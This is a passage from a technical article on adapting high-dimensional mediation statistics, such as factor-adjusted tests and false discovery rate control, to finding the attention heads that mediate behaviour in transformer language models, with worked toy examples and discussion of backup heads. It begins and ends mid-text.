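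A rough check is to count all 299,813 sites in the formula. The strongest site, with a p-value of about 0.00000085, would still pass at 10% if fewer than about 39% of all sites respond to age. The other two would pass only if fewer than about 0.5% respond.

Screening on the same data is common in this field. HIMA2 also keeps the candidates with the largest estimated products before computing p-values, according to *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*. FADMT's simulations do not address the issue, because they test all 500 components without screening.

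The standard remedy is to screen on one part of the data and test on another, so that the selection cannot distort the p-values. With 811 patients, splitting the data would considerably reduce power. A researcher studying a language model can usually avoid that loss by generating more prompts.

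## Applying factor adjustment to a transformer

A search of a network can produce a table of activations and a table of intervention effects. FADMT uses the activation table and estimates the link from each component to the output by regression, as if the researcher could only observe the network. FarmTest can instead use the table of intervention effects.

Nobody appears to have published either application. The closest work on networks uses other corrections. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR for sparse autoencoder features with knockoffs, which are artificial copies used for comparison. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tests hundreds of heads in video-generating models. Switching from the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure shortened every list of heads but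 did not change the conclusions.

### Route one: regression on the activation table

Take 1,000 attention heads and 300 prompts, with the change from "nurse" to "man" as the exposure.

1. Write 300 different sentences, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it mentions the nurse or the man.
2. Run the model once on each prompt. Record one number per head and the logit difference, and subtract the average from every column.
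3. Regress each head's column on the exposure. Keep the p-value for the first link and the residuals.
4. Find the K leading principal components of the 300 × 1,000 table of residuals and subtract them.
5. Regress the logit difference on the exposure, the K factors and the 1,000 idiosyncratic parts, using the debiased lasso. Keep each head's p-value for the second link.
6. Take the larger of each head's two p-values and apply FADMT's cut-off rule.

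The coin toss ensures that the exposure is related to the sentence's other properties only by chance. The sentences have to differ because two versions of the same sentence would not be independent observations. Building the table takes only 300 runs of the model.

### Route two: FarmTest on the effect table

1. Write 300 sentences in both versions. Run the model on all 600 prompts and save the output of every head.
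2. Rerun each nurse prompt 1,000 times, each time giving one head the output it had on the matching man prompt. Enter the change in the logit difference in the effect table.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix of the 1,000 columns robustly, and compute the loadings from its K leading eigenvectors.
4. Regress the 1,000 column means on the loadings with the Huber loss. This estimates the average value of each factor in these 300 prompts.
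5. From each column mean, subtract the head's loadings times these averages. Divide the result by the standard error of the idiosyncratic part.
6. Apply FarmTest's cut-off rule.

Patching rules out confounding between a head and the output, but shared factors can still make the table's columns correlated.

Each head also needs only one test, because an entry already combines both links. The composite null and its three cases disappear.

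Filling the table this way takes 300,000 reruns. Attribution patching can fill it with far less compute, but with the systematic errors described earlier. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used a compromise on the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B as the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records. It screened all the heads by attribution at each decision, then measured little more than the top 40 by exact ablation. Saha Roy calls the screen only moderately faithful to the exact effects. A researcher who copies this design should screen and test on separate prompts.

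Step 2 is also easy to program wrongly, and no later statistical correction can fix the error. Each attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads, so the researcher has to alter a head's output before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared this procedure with a natural-looking but incorrect one that overwrites a slice of the mixed output. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared none.

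The theorem behind FarmTest does not quite cover a table of this size. Fan and colleagues require n × log(n), which is about 1,700 for 300 prompts, to be small compared with the number of columns. This condition keeps the error in step 4 small compared with the standard error of a column mean. It may be stricter than necessary, since FarmTest did well in simulations with 100 rows and 500 columns, where n × log(n) is about 460.

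### How far a regression can be from an intervention

Route one assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how badly a regression on activations can mislead. They selected features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B using an importance score that allows for dependence between features, followed by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They then regressed the log-probability of the model's answer on each selected feature and compared the slope with the effect of moving the activation slightly in the feature's direction. The median ratio of this effect to the slope was only 2.8% to 4.6%.

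For a small, fixed change of this kind, the gap has two parts. One comes from curvature, because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the network's slope at any one prompt. The other comes from omitted variables, because a feature can rise together with other features that cause the effect. Each part was typically 40% to 90% of the size of the slope. Route one puts all the heads into one regression, which should reduce the second part but not the first. The comparison may also make route one look worse than it is, because the regressions used groups of at most 11 prompts.

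However, 300 prompts are still few for 1,000 heads, because the activations in the table can vary in at most 299 of 1,000 possible directions. Two networks could produce identical activations and outputs on all 300 prompts but respond quite differently when the researcher moves one head alone. Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from activations and outputs can distinguish such networks unless the researcher restricts the possible kinds of response. Route one does so by assuming straight lines and few second links.

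In the simplest example, two components always have the same value, and the network uses only the second. A regression on the first gives a slope of 1, although changing the first does nothing. Real heads can come close to this, since a head's activation can often be predicted well from a few other heads. Factor adjustment does not help, because if a head is a combination of a few others, its idiosyncratic part is the same combination of their idiosyncratic parts.

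Guo and colleagues also removed single features and compared the change in the output with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from the regression. Where the output changed, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression used only the last position in the text, where many of the features were inactive. But the gradient also predicted the size of the change more accurately in all four models.

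The product of two average links can also miss an indirect effect when the links vary together across prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts, the exposure raises a head's activation by 1 and each unit of activation raises the output by 1. On the other half, the exposure lowers the activation by 1 and each unit lowers the output by 1. The indirect effect is 1 on every prompt, so every entry in that head's column of the effect table would be 1. But route one would find neither link, because both average to zero.

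### Layers that feed later layers

FADMT's equations place the mediators side by side, but a head in an early layer affects heads in later ones. With one early head and one late head, the equations should be:

M₁ = a₁X + u₁

M₂ = a₂X + dM₁ + u₂

Y = b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

Here d is the effect of the early head on the late one, and the direct effect of the exposure is left out. The two routes then estimate different quantities:

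| Head | Route one | Route two |
|---|---|---|
| Early | a₁b₁ | a₁(b₁ + db₂) |
| Late | (a₂ + da₁)b₂ | (a₂ + da₁)b₂ |

The regression in route one holds the late head fixed, so it measures only the part of the early head's effect that bypasses the late head. Suppose the early head detects the man, the late head copies this information, and only the late head affects the output directly. Then a₁ = d = b₂ = 1 and a₂ = b₁ = 0. Route one estimates the early head's effect as zero, although patching that head changes the output by 1. Across a whole transformer, route one would miss early heads that act only through later ones, no matter how many prompts were used.

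Route two finds both heads but counts the path through them twice, so the effects in the table can add up to more than the total effect. To get only the direct part, a₁b₁, the researcher can rerun the prompt with all later heads frozen at their original values.

The problem is harder for researchers who cannot intervene. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that an early mediator is a confounder for a late one because it affects both the late mediator and the outcome. Since the treatment also changes the early mediator, researchers who have measured it still need further assumptions, such as linear equations, to determine the late mediator's indirect effect. Zhou and Wodtke recommend other quantities, including effects along specific paths. These involve combinations that never occur in one person, such as the late mediator's value with treatment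 and the early mediator's value without it. In a network, a researcher can produce such combinations by choosing which saved values to insert where.

### Prompts that share a template

Both methods assume that the rows of the table are independent. Researchers often generate prompts by filling in a template, such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", which the model has to complete with a later year. Méloux and colleagues used generated prompts in all three of their tasks.

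Suppose the 300 prompts come from ten templates with 30 prompts each, and that the template accounts for 10% of the idiosyncratic variance in a column of the effect table. The variance of the column's mean is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, which makes the 300 prompts equivalent to about 77 independent ones. A test at the 5% level that assumes independence would falsely select about 32% of the idle heads.

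Route one is less sensitive to templates if they only raise or lower activations and outputs. The coin toss makes the exposure unrelated to the template, so templates don't distort the test of the first link. For the second link, the error depends on the template's share of the variance in the head multiplied by its share of the variance in the unexplained part of the output. If both shares are 10%, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 29 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.29 times what the test assumes, and a 5% test reports about 8% of the idle heads. But if the exposure's effect on a head differs between templates, the first link has the same problem as route two.

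In route two, factor adjustment removes the part of the template's influence that many heads share. Step 4 estimates the average factor from the heads, so the subtraction does not require the prompts behind that average to be independent. The part specific to each head remains, and the simplest remedy is to write more templates, or to average the results within each template and treat the templates as the rows.

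### An output without noise

Shi and colleagues assume that the output contains random noise, independent of the exposure and the mediators. Apart from possible tiny rounding differences, a network has no such noise, because the prompt determines both the activations and the output. The regression's noise term instead contains whatever a linear combination of the 1,000 recorded numbers does not explain, including nonlinear effects and the contribution of components outside the table.

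The test is still valid if an unused head varies independently of everything the network uses, because the random choice of prompts then provides the randomness the test needs. But it reports unused heads too often when the head's activation and the unexplained part of the output tend to be large in magnitude on the same prompts. Suppose both are three times as large on half the prompts as on the other half, but their signs are unrelated. The prompts with the largest activations, which influence the slope most, then also have the largest errors. A test at the 5% level reports the unused head in about 13% of studies, and a test at the 1% level in about 4.4%.

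Heads that share a scale in this way can be uncorrelated, so factor adjustment does not remove the problem. Standard errors that allow the noise to vary between prompts would correct it, but FADMT's formula uses a single noise variance. In route two, the idiosyncratic part is the variation of an effect from prompt to prompt, so the route does not need noise in the output.

### Many heads that affect the output

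FADMT allows only a few components to have a second link. By the expression given earlier, for 300 prompts and 1,000 heads, the number of these components plus the number of factors plus one should be small compared with about 0.4. Real networks seem to be far from meeting this condition. In Saha Roy's study, 591 of the 1,600 heads had a statistically significant effect even where the model was not deciding anything. Removing a head also changes the heads after it, so fewer than 591 may have a direct link of the kind FADMT estimates. The large effects were concentrated in far fewer heads, and removing eight of them eliminated 62% of the model's preference for the first letter of a diagnosis code.

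*Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) presents a method that works however many mediators affect the outcome. The method splits the data in half. It estimates the first links on one half by ordinary regression, and the second links on the other half with a penalty that shrinks all coefficients instead of setting most of them to zero. It then uses a calculated constant to correct for the shrinkage. The method also works when there are more mediators than observations.

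In exchange, it requires the parts of the mediators that the exposure and measured background variables do not explain to be independent of each other. If the mediators' covariance matrix is known, Lahiry and colleagues extend the estimate of the total indirect effect to correlated mediators by first transforming them into uncorrelated combinations. This leaves the total unchanged, but each new mediator is a mixture of heads, so its result cannot be attributed to a single head. The individual estimates are also not normally distributed when a component has neither link, which is probably the most common case in a search. Unlike FADMT, this method allows many second links, but it needs the correlations to be known, which FADMT does not. A transformer probably has many second links and unknown correlations, so it probably meets neither method's requirements.

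Even if the lasso estimated every link correctly, FADMT's cut-off rule would still undercount false reports. Suppose that 580 of the 1,000 heads have neither link, 100 have only the first, 300 have only the second and 20 have both. Assume that the tests almost always detect a real link, and take a cut-off of 0.01:

| Case | Heads | Expected false reports | FADMT's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither link | 580 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
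| Only the first | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the second | 300 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Both links | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4.06 | 1.29 |

FADMT treats heads with only the second link as if they had neither, so it calculates a 0.0001 chance of passing for each of these 300 heads, when the actual chance is 0.01. The study reports about 24 heads. FADMT estimates the share of false discoveries among them at about 5%, but the actual share is about 17%.

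At a target of 10%, the rule would choose a cut-off of about 0.021 and report between 28 and 29 heads, of which about 8.5, or 30%, would be false. As the table shows, the rule counts the mediators among the possible false reports, which makes it slightly too cautious. It therefore becomes too optimistic roughly when heads with only the second link outnumber the mediators.

These figures are averages over studies. If a factor also makes the first-link tests correlated, many more of the 300 heads can pass in some studies than in others. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, and the factor's chance correlation with the exposure is two standard errors, about 12 of the 300 would pass instead of three.

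Counting the three cases separately, as Dai and colleagues do, would give the correct average of 4.06 if the researcher could estimate each case's share. Plain Benjamini-Hochberg would also be safe here, but with the loss of power described earlier.

### When the shared effect is not zero on average

Route two avoids the undercounting but can change the hypothesis that the researcher is testing. FarmTest assumes that the latent factors average zero over the population of prompts. In an effect table they may not. Let gᵢ be the strength, on prompt i, of an effect that many heads share, and let m be its average over all prompts. The entry for head j is then

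Dᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + τⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where λⱼ is the head's loading, τⱼ is the part of its average effect that the shared effect does not account for, and εᵢⱼ is the idiosyncratic part. The head's true average effect, which the researcher wants to test, is λⱼm + τⱼ. Its column mean is

D̄ⱼ = λⱼḡ + τⱼ + ε̄ⱼ

where ḡ is the average of gᵢ in the sample.

In FarmTest's model, the factor is gᵢ − m, which has mean zero, so step 4 should estimate ḡ − m, the part of ḡ that is due to chance. But the regression uses only the column means and the loadings. If τⱼ is zero for most heads, the line that fits those heads has a slope of ḡ. Step 5 then subtracts λⱼḡ, which leaves only τⱼ and noise. The procedure therefore tests whether a head's effect differs from what the shared effect predicts for a head with that loading, rather than whether the head's effect is zero.

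In this example, m is 0.5 and ḡ is 0.6. The five heads have no idiosyncratic noise, and most of the other heads in the table follow the shared pattern:

| Head | Loading | True average effect | Column mean | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

P and S have the same average effect, but only S can still be reported. The procedure may also report T, which has no average effect, because the shared effect predicts 0.6 for a head with T's loading.

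This can happen even when most heads are idle. Suppose only 20 heads mediate the behaviour, and their effects are all larger on prompts where the logit difference is easily changed. The other 980 heads have no effect and no loading. The loadings of the 20 mediators are then proportional to their average effects, and heads without a loading have no influence on the slope in step 4, so the subtraction removes all 20 real effects. FarmTest's theory excludes this case because the factor is not pervasive, but step 3 will still include the factor if it is among the K largest sources of shared variation.

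FarmTest scales every factor to have a variance of 1, which makes it possible to check whether a factor averages zero. If its true mean is zero, its average over 300 independent prompts has a standard error of 1/√300, or about 0.058. An estimate of 0.6 is more than ten standard errors from zero, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. If K factors all have a true mean of zero, 300 times the sum of their squared estimates should roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. In the example, which has one factor, this statistic is 108 and the 5% threshold is 3.84. If the prompts share templates, the standard error is larger and the threshold has to be higher.

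A large value does not determine which hypothesis to test. If the shared effect only reflects how easily any disturbance moves the output, the researcher may want to know which heads do more than that, in which case the usual subtraction is appropriate. To test the original hypothesis instead, the researcher can subtract only the chance part, λⱼ(ḡ − m). This requires an estimate of m, which the researcher can get in a network because prompts are easy to generate. Patching ten heads with high loadings on 10,000 further prompts would take 100,000 reruns. In the example, these reruns would show that P's average effect is 0.5 rather than 0.6, so the chance part is 0.1 for a loading of 1. Subtracting 0.1 times the loading from each column mean gives 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0, which are the true average effects.

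## When the shared direction is itself the mediator

If a researcher subtracts too much from an effect table, they can measure the factor's true average and correct the result. The regression on the activation table can also remove a real effect when the exposure affects the output through the same factor that the method subtracts. In that case, adding more prompts doesn't recover the effect.

### Ten components and one direction

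Consider a toy network in which one direction in the residual stream drives the output. Let D be the stream's content along that direction:

D = X + W

Y = D + ξ

Mⱼ = D + uⱼ

X is the exposure, and W is everything else in the prompt that affects the direction. Both have variance 1. Y is the output, which includes a small disturbance ξ with variance 0.25. Ten components respond to the direction, and each adds a private term uⱼ with variance 0.9. We assume these terms sum to zero on every prompt, which keeps the algebra exact and gives any two of them a correlation of −1/9.

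Suppose the researcher tests the components one at a time on 300 prompts. The exposure raises each component by 1, with a z-score of about 13. Regressing the output on the exposure and one component gives that component a coefficient of about 0.53, with a z-score of about 15. All ten components pass both tests.

The factor-adjusted procedure of Shi and colleagues gives a different result:

1. Regressing each component on the exposure leaves the residual W + uⱼ.
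2. The covariance matrix of the ten residuals has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 1. The leading factor is the average of the residuals, which is W. Subtracting it leaves uⱼ.
3. The output equals X + W + ξ. The exposure and the factor explain all of it except ξ, so every uⱼ gets a coefficient of zero.

A component can now pass the test of its second link only by chance, so the list will usually be empty.

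### Readers and writers

The components in this network only read the direction. Nothing downstream uses their activations, so none of them is a mediator and the empty list is correct. The single-component tests produced ten false positives.

Now reverse the arrows between the components and the direction:

Mⱼ = X + V + eⱼ

D = (M₁ + … + M₁₀)/10

Y = D + ξ

V is a shared influence with variance 0.9, and the eⱼ are independent with variance 1. Each component now writes a tenth of the direction. Raising any one component by 1 raises the output by 0.1, so all ten are mediators, and together they carry the whole effect of the exposure.

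The two networks have the same covariances. In both, once the exposure is accounted for, each component has a variance of 1.9, a covariance of 0.9 with every other component and a covariance of 1 with the output. If W, V and the noise terms are normally distributed, the data from the two networks have exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only recorded activations and outputs must therefore treat them alike:

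| Network | Actual mediators | Single-component tests report | Adjusted regression reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | none | all ten | none |
| Writers | all ten | all ten | none |

The adjusted regression misses the writers because their idiosyncratic parts also add up to zero. Their true coefficients of 0.1 therefore fit no better than zeros, and the lasso sets them to zero because it penalises nonzero coefficients.

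Factor adjustment is most likely to remove a direction that much of the network uses, because pervasive factors are the easiest to find.

Two patterns in the regression output are together a warning sign that the exposure may act through the factor. In the toy network, the exposure moves every component in proportion to its loading, and the factor has a coefficient of 1 in the equation for the output. Shi and colleagues treat that coefficient as a nuisance parameter. Both patterns appear whether the components are readers or writers.

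### An intervention that separates them

To tell readers from writers, the researcher has to change something inside the network. Take a prompt and a matched prompt on which the exposure is higher by 1, and copy values from the second run into the first. To copy the direction alone, the researcher replaces the stream's content along it and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The output then changes as follows:

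| Values copied from the matched prompt | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0 | 0.1 |
| All ten components | 0 | 1 |
| The direction | 1 | 1 |
| All ten components, with the direction held at its original value | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows distinguish the two networks. The third shows that the direction is a mediator in both, and the fourth shows that the writers act only through it.

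In a transformer, a head can read a direction in one layer and write to it again for later layers. Such a head counts as a writer, and copying its value changes the output. But the effect of a single writer may be very small. If 1,000 components wrote equal shares of a direction with an effect of 1, each would have an effect of 0.001, and a test of individual components could miss all of them.

### Latent factors as mediators

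Factor-Adjusted Regression for Mediation Analysis (FARMA) gives latent factors the opposite role. *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates* (Yadav, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, which treats the factors as the mediators and the measured variables as noisy surrogates for them. Its forerunner is a 2019 method by Derkach and colleagues. *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data* describes that earlier method as one in which a few unmeasured mediators transmit the effect and also change the measured variables. It counts a measured variable as active if it is associated with a latent mediator, so it would probably select the readers in the toy network too.

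FARMA does not select individual variables. It estimates how much of the exposure's effect passes through the factors as a group. Leaving out background variables, its model for an exposure that is either absent (0) or present (1) is

f = δ₀ + noise without the exposure, and δ₁ + noise with it

Y = α₀ + γ₀·f + noise without the exposure, and α₁ + γ₁·f + noise with it

Mⱼ = λⱼ·f + uⱼ

Here f holds the latent mediators, and the measured variables Mⱼ have no effect on the output. The indirect effect is γ₁·(δ₁ − δ₀), which is the change in the factors multiplied by their effect on the output when the exposure is present.

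With a fixed number of surrogates, the data generally do not determine this effect, because measurement noise makes the factor look less influential than it is. Suppose there is one factor, with variance 1 after accounting for the exposure, and each surrogate adds independent noise with variance 1. The average of ten surrogates contains noise with variance 0.1. A regression on this average recovers only 1/1.1, or 91%, of the factor's effect, and the missing part of the indirect effect appears as a direct effect. With 1,000 surrogates, the loss is 0.1%. Yadav and colleagues prove more generally that if the factors are pervasive, the error is at most proportional to one over the number of surrogates, so it approaches zero as more surrogates are measured.

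Their estimator has five steps:

1. Split the observations into two halves. On one half, find the leading eigenvectors of the surrogates' covariance matrix.
2. On the other half, use these eigenvectors to compute factor scores.
3. Regress the outcome on the scores, separately for exposed and unexposed observations. This gives estimates of the α and γ terms.
4. Weight the scores by the estimated γ₁ and compare their averages with and without the exposure. The difference is the indirect effect.
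5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The full method also estimates latent background factors from a second set of surrogates and includes them in each regression. Those factors have to capture all confounding.

Yadav and colleagues simulated three latent mediators with 500 to 5,000 surrogates and 500 to 2,500 observations. They estimated the expected outcome with the exposure present but the mediators at their unexposed level, which is the hardest part of the indirect effect to learn. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 96% of runs. The theory requires far more surrogates than observations, and a researcher with 1,000 heads and 10,000 prompts would not meet that requirement. But the intervals were still accurate with 500 surrogates and 2,500 observations, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary.

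Using more factors than exist did little harm, but using too few greatly reduced coverage. With 2,500 surrogates, little noise and only one factor for each set of surrogates, coverage fell from 57% at 500 observations to 3% at 2,500 because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Yadav and colleagues analysed records of depressive symptoms, cognitive impairment and methylation at 3,206 sites from 649 people. Depression was associated with an impairment score 3.62 points higher. The estimated effect through the methylation factors was 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.49. The researchers caution that the selected sites may not capture every relevant process. They also kept only enough factors to explain half of the variance, so they could have left out a factor that explains little variance but strongly affects cognition.

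Zhao, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators*, raise the same concern about variance-based methods in general. A direction that explains much of the variation among mediators need not be the one that matters for the outcome, so they learn the weights from the outcome. They also focus on the joint effect, because they think the assumptions needed to separate the mediators' individual effects are rarely defensible when all the mediators measure one process.

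In the toy network, FARMA's factor would be the average of the ten components, which equals D. Without sampling error, the method would find an indirect effect of 1 and no direct effect. That is correct for the direction with both readers and writers, but it does not identify which components write it. Shi and colleagues instead test whether each measured variable has an effect of its own. Inside a network, a researcher could use the factor analysis only to propose a direction and then measure its effect by patching, which avoids the assumptions about confounding.

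### Sentiment as an example

Real language models contain directions that many components share. For example, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models that runs from positive text to negative text.

In their main ablation experiment, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b classify film reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction at every position and layer reduced accuracy to 62% and cut the logit difference by 71%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. The abstract's figure of 76% is the 38-point drop in accuracy divided by the 50 points between chance and perfect accuracy.

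Tigges and colleagues also reported that nearly half of this effect passes through commas, where the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase. That is true for accuracy, which fell by 18 points when they removed the direction only at commas and by 38 points when they removed it everywhere. But the logit difference fell by 18% and 71% respectively, so by that measure the commas' share was only about a quarter.

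In the circuit they traced in GPT-2 small, two heads write sentiment to the last occurrence of the word "movie", and later heads read it there and write to the position where the model predicts the next word. Factor adjustment could remove the sentiment these heads share, and with it the evidence that they are mediators.

The method used to estimate the direction matters a great deal. In Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between pairs of reviews. Swapping along a direction trained to change the output reversed the model's preference in 53.5% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the first principal component of the activations of positive and negative adjectives. Both directions were related to sentiment, but the principal component captured much less of what the model used.

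Newer models give similar ablation results. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a positive-negative axis lowered the accuracy of sentiment readout in three models, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions of equal size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The paper describes this as consistent with the axis being a mediator, but not as proof.

A single direction nevertheless leaves out much of what changes with sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. They measured how the activations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models differed between the two versions. Averaged over events, the differences all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But that direction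 typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference for a single event.

The remainder was partly systematic and varied with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the tone-related part, judges found the steered text the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. An exposure that reverses sentiment can therefore move several directions that affect different aspects of the output. If the adjustment removes only one of them, the others remain in the parts treated as idiosyncratic.

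Other behaviours also depend mostly, but not entirely, on one direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for a response pattern called derailing on each half of a set of test items. Removing the direction reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other, also out of 50.

### When several writers can replace one another

The interventions on the toy network assume that the writers' contributions add up. If instead any one of the ten is enough to produce the output, the result depends on the direction of the patch. Copying one writer from the higher-exposure run into the lower-exposure run still changes the output, which identifies it as a writer. Copying one the other way changes nothing, because the other nine still produce the output, so the writer looks like a reader. Copying all ten distinguishes writers from readers in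 either direction. Removing components one at a time can also mislead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that when two components are interchangeable, a search that discards whatever seems unnecessary drops the first one it tests and keeps the second.

For this reason, altering a single unit in a trained network can have almost no effect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that altering one unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to the feature being spread over many units, and recommends ablating directions instead.

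Some components seem to matter only after others fail, which researchers call self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. Removing its three main heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. No correction for multiple testing can find such a backup in an effect table, because the effects in its column really are zero.

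To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher has to know the main heads in advance. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance.

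Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups are dormant. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. As they gradually moved these neurons from their original values towards those on a matched statement of the opposite kind, the contributions of later components changed roughly linearly. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposition weakened as the signal did, and this weakening can look like a backup switching on.

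They found the same pattern in the name-completion circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test opposed the signal. If this account is right, many backups have a negative effect even in the intact model, and a two-sided test on the effect table could detect them. Factor adjustment could still hide them, because they respond to the same signal as the components they oppose.

But redundancy is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that the models used to represent whether something is alive, repeated the search on what remained, and found no strong, compact backup.

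## What a component with no relevant effect looks like

A fully dormant backup head has a column of exact zeros in the effect table. Few other components do, because altering almost any of them changes the input to later components and so changes the output slightly, even when the component is unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose that ablating a head changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the expected z-score is 0.5, and a test of zero effect will rarely detect the head. With 10,000 prompts, the expected z-score is 5, and the test will almost always detect it. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then reports this head, it counts as a true discovery, because the null hypothesis was that its effect is exactly zero. If all 1,000 components in a search have tiny effects of this kind, a list of all 1,000 has a false discovery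 proportion of zero but is useless for narrowing the search.

Patching between matched prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a component whose activation differs even slightly between them will usually still move the output. Researchers have therefore tried other null hypotheses:

| Null hypothesis | What the researcher compares the effect with | What a rejection suggests |
|---|---|---|
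| Zero effect | Zero | The component affects the output |
| Generic effect | The component's own effect where the behaviour is absent | It matters more when the behaviour is present |
| Matched component | The effects of random components of the same kind, often from the same layers | It matters more than similar components do |
| Random network | The same analysis of an untrained network | Training produced the result |

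### Heads that matter where the model decides nothing

Saha Roy measured generic effects directly in the study of diagnosis codes. Each code starts with a letter, and Qwen3-14B names the codes in its written reasoning. For comparison, Saha Roy picked 2,000 positions in the reasoning, 20 in each of 100 texts, all at least eight tokens from any code, and treated a random letter as the answer at each position. A head's effect was how much ablating it lowered the model's preference for that letter over the others. Since the letter was random, no head could have been helping the model choose it.

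Saha Roy averaged each head's effects within each text, ran a t-test across the 100 averages and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. Of the 1,600 heads, 309 had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. If the tests were valid, only about 30 of these 591 heads should have an average effect of zero.

Saha Roy's explanation is that some heads sharpen or flatten the whole distribution over letters. Suppose three letters have logits of 1, 0 and −1, and the preference for a letter is measured by its margin, which is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. For a letter chosen at random, the margin averages −0.92. A head that doubles the gaps, giving logits of 2, 0 and −2, lowers the average to −1.42. It does so in every text without favouring any particular letter.

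Estimation error may also have contributed. Saha Roy measured exact effects for an average of only about 26 heads per null position and used attribution for the rest. In a check on ten decisions, attribution correlated with exact effects at only 0.36, because a programming error cut off every path through later attention layers. Attribution errors tend to repeat across prompts, so some of the 591 heads may have a consistent error instead of a consistent effect.

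To remove generic effects, Saha Roy subtracted each head's average effect at the null positions from its average effect at real decisions. A check of one half of the null positions against the other found no significant heads in either direction. This shows that the test behaves well when both sides have the same average effect, but not that the subtraction removes generic effects from real decisions, where the target is usually the model's top-ranked letter instead of a random one.

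The sharpening head in the example shows how the subtraction can fail. It raises the margin of the top letter from 0.69 to 1.87, so its effect at a decision is 1.19. Its effect at null positions is −0.51. Subtracting the null effect from the decision effect gives about 1.69, which exaggerates the generic effect instead of cancelling it. In the real data, the rankings of heads at decisions and at null positions had a correlation of −0.24. Saha Roy takes this as evidence that generic heads and decision heads are different heads, but a weak negative correlation would also fit if some heads were sharpening heads.

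The subtraction also left a long list. For the decision about a code's first letter, 429 heads had a significant positive score and 546 a significant negative one, together 61% of all heads. Effect size distinguished a small group of 92 heads, which accounted for 80% of the total importance. Saha Roy then tested the top-ranked heads as sets. Copying the outputs of the top eight into a run on another patient's record restored 67% of the original preference, while copying those of eight random heads restored none.

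An earlier version of the method, which scored each head by how closely its output pointed towards the average embedding of the correct codes, failed more completely. When Saha Roy tested it on data with no real signal, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% reported at least one head in all 800 trials, instead of the expected maximum of about 80. Each head had a stable alignment with any fixed direction, so repeated measurements of the same head mostly repeated the same offset.

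### What factor adjustment would have done

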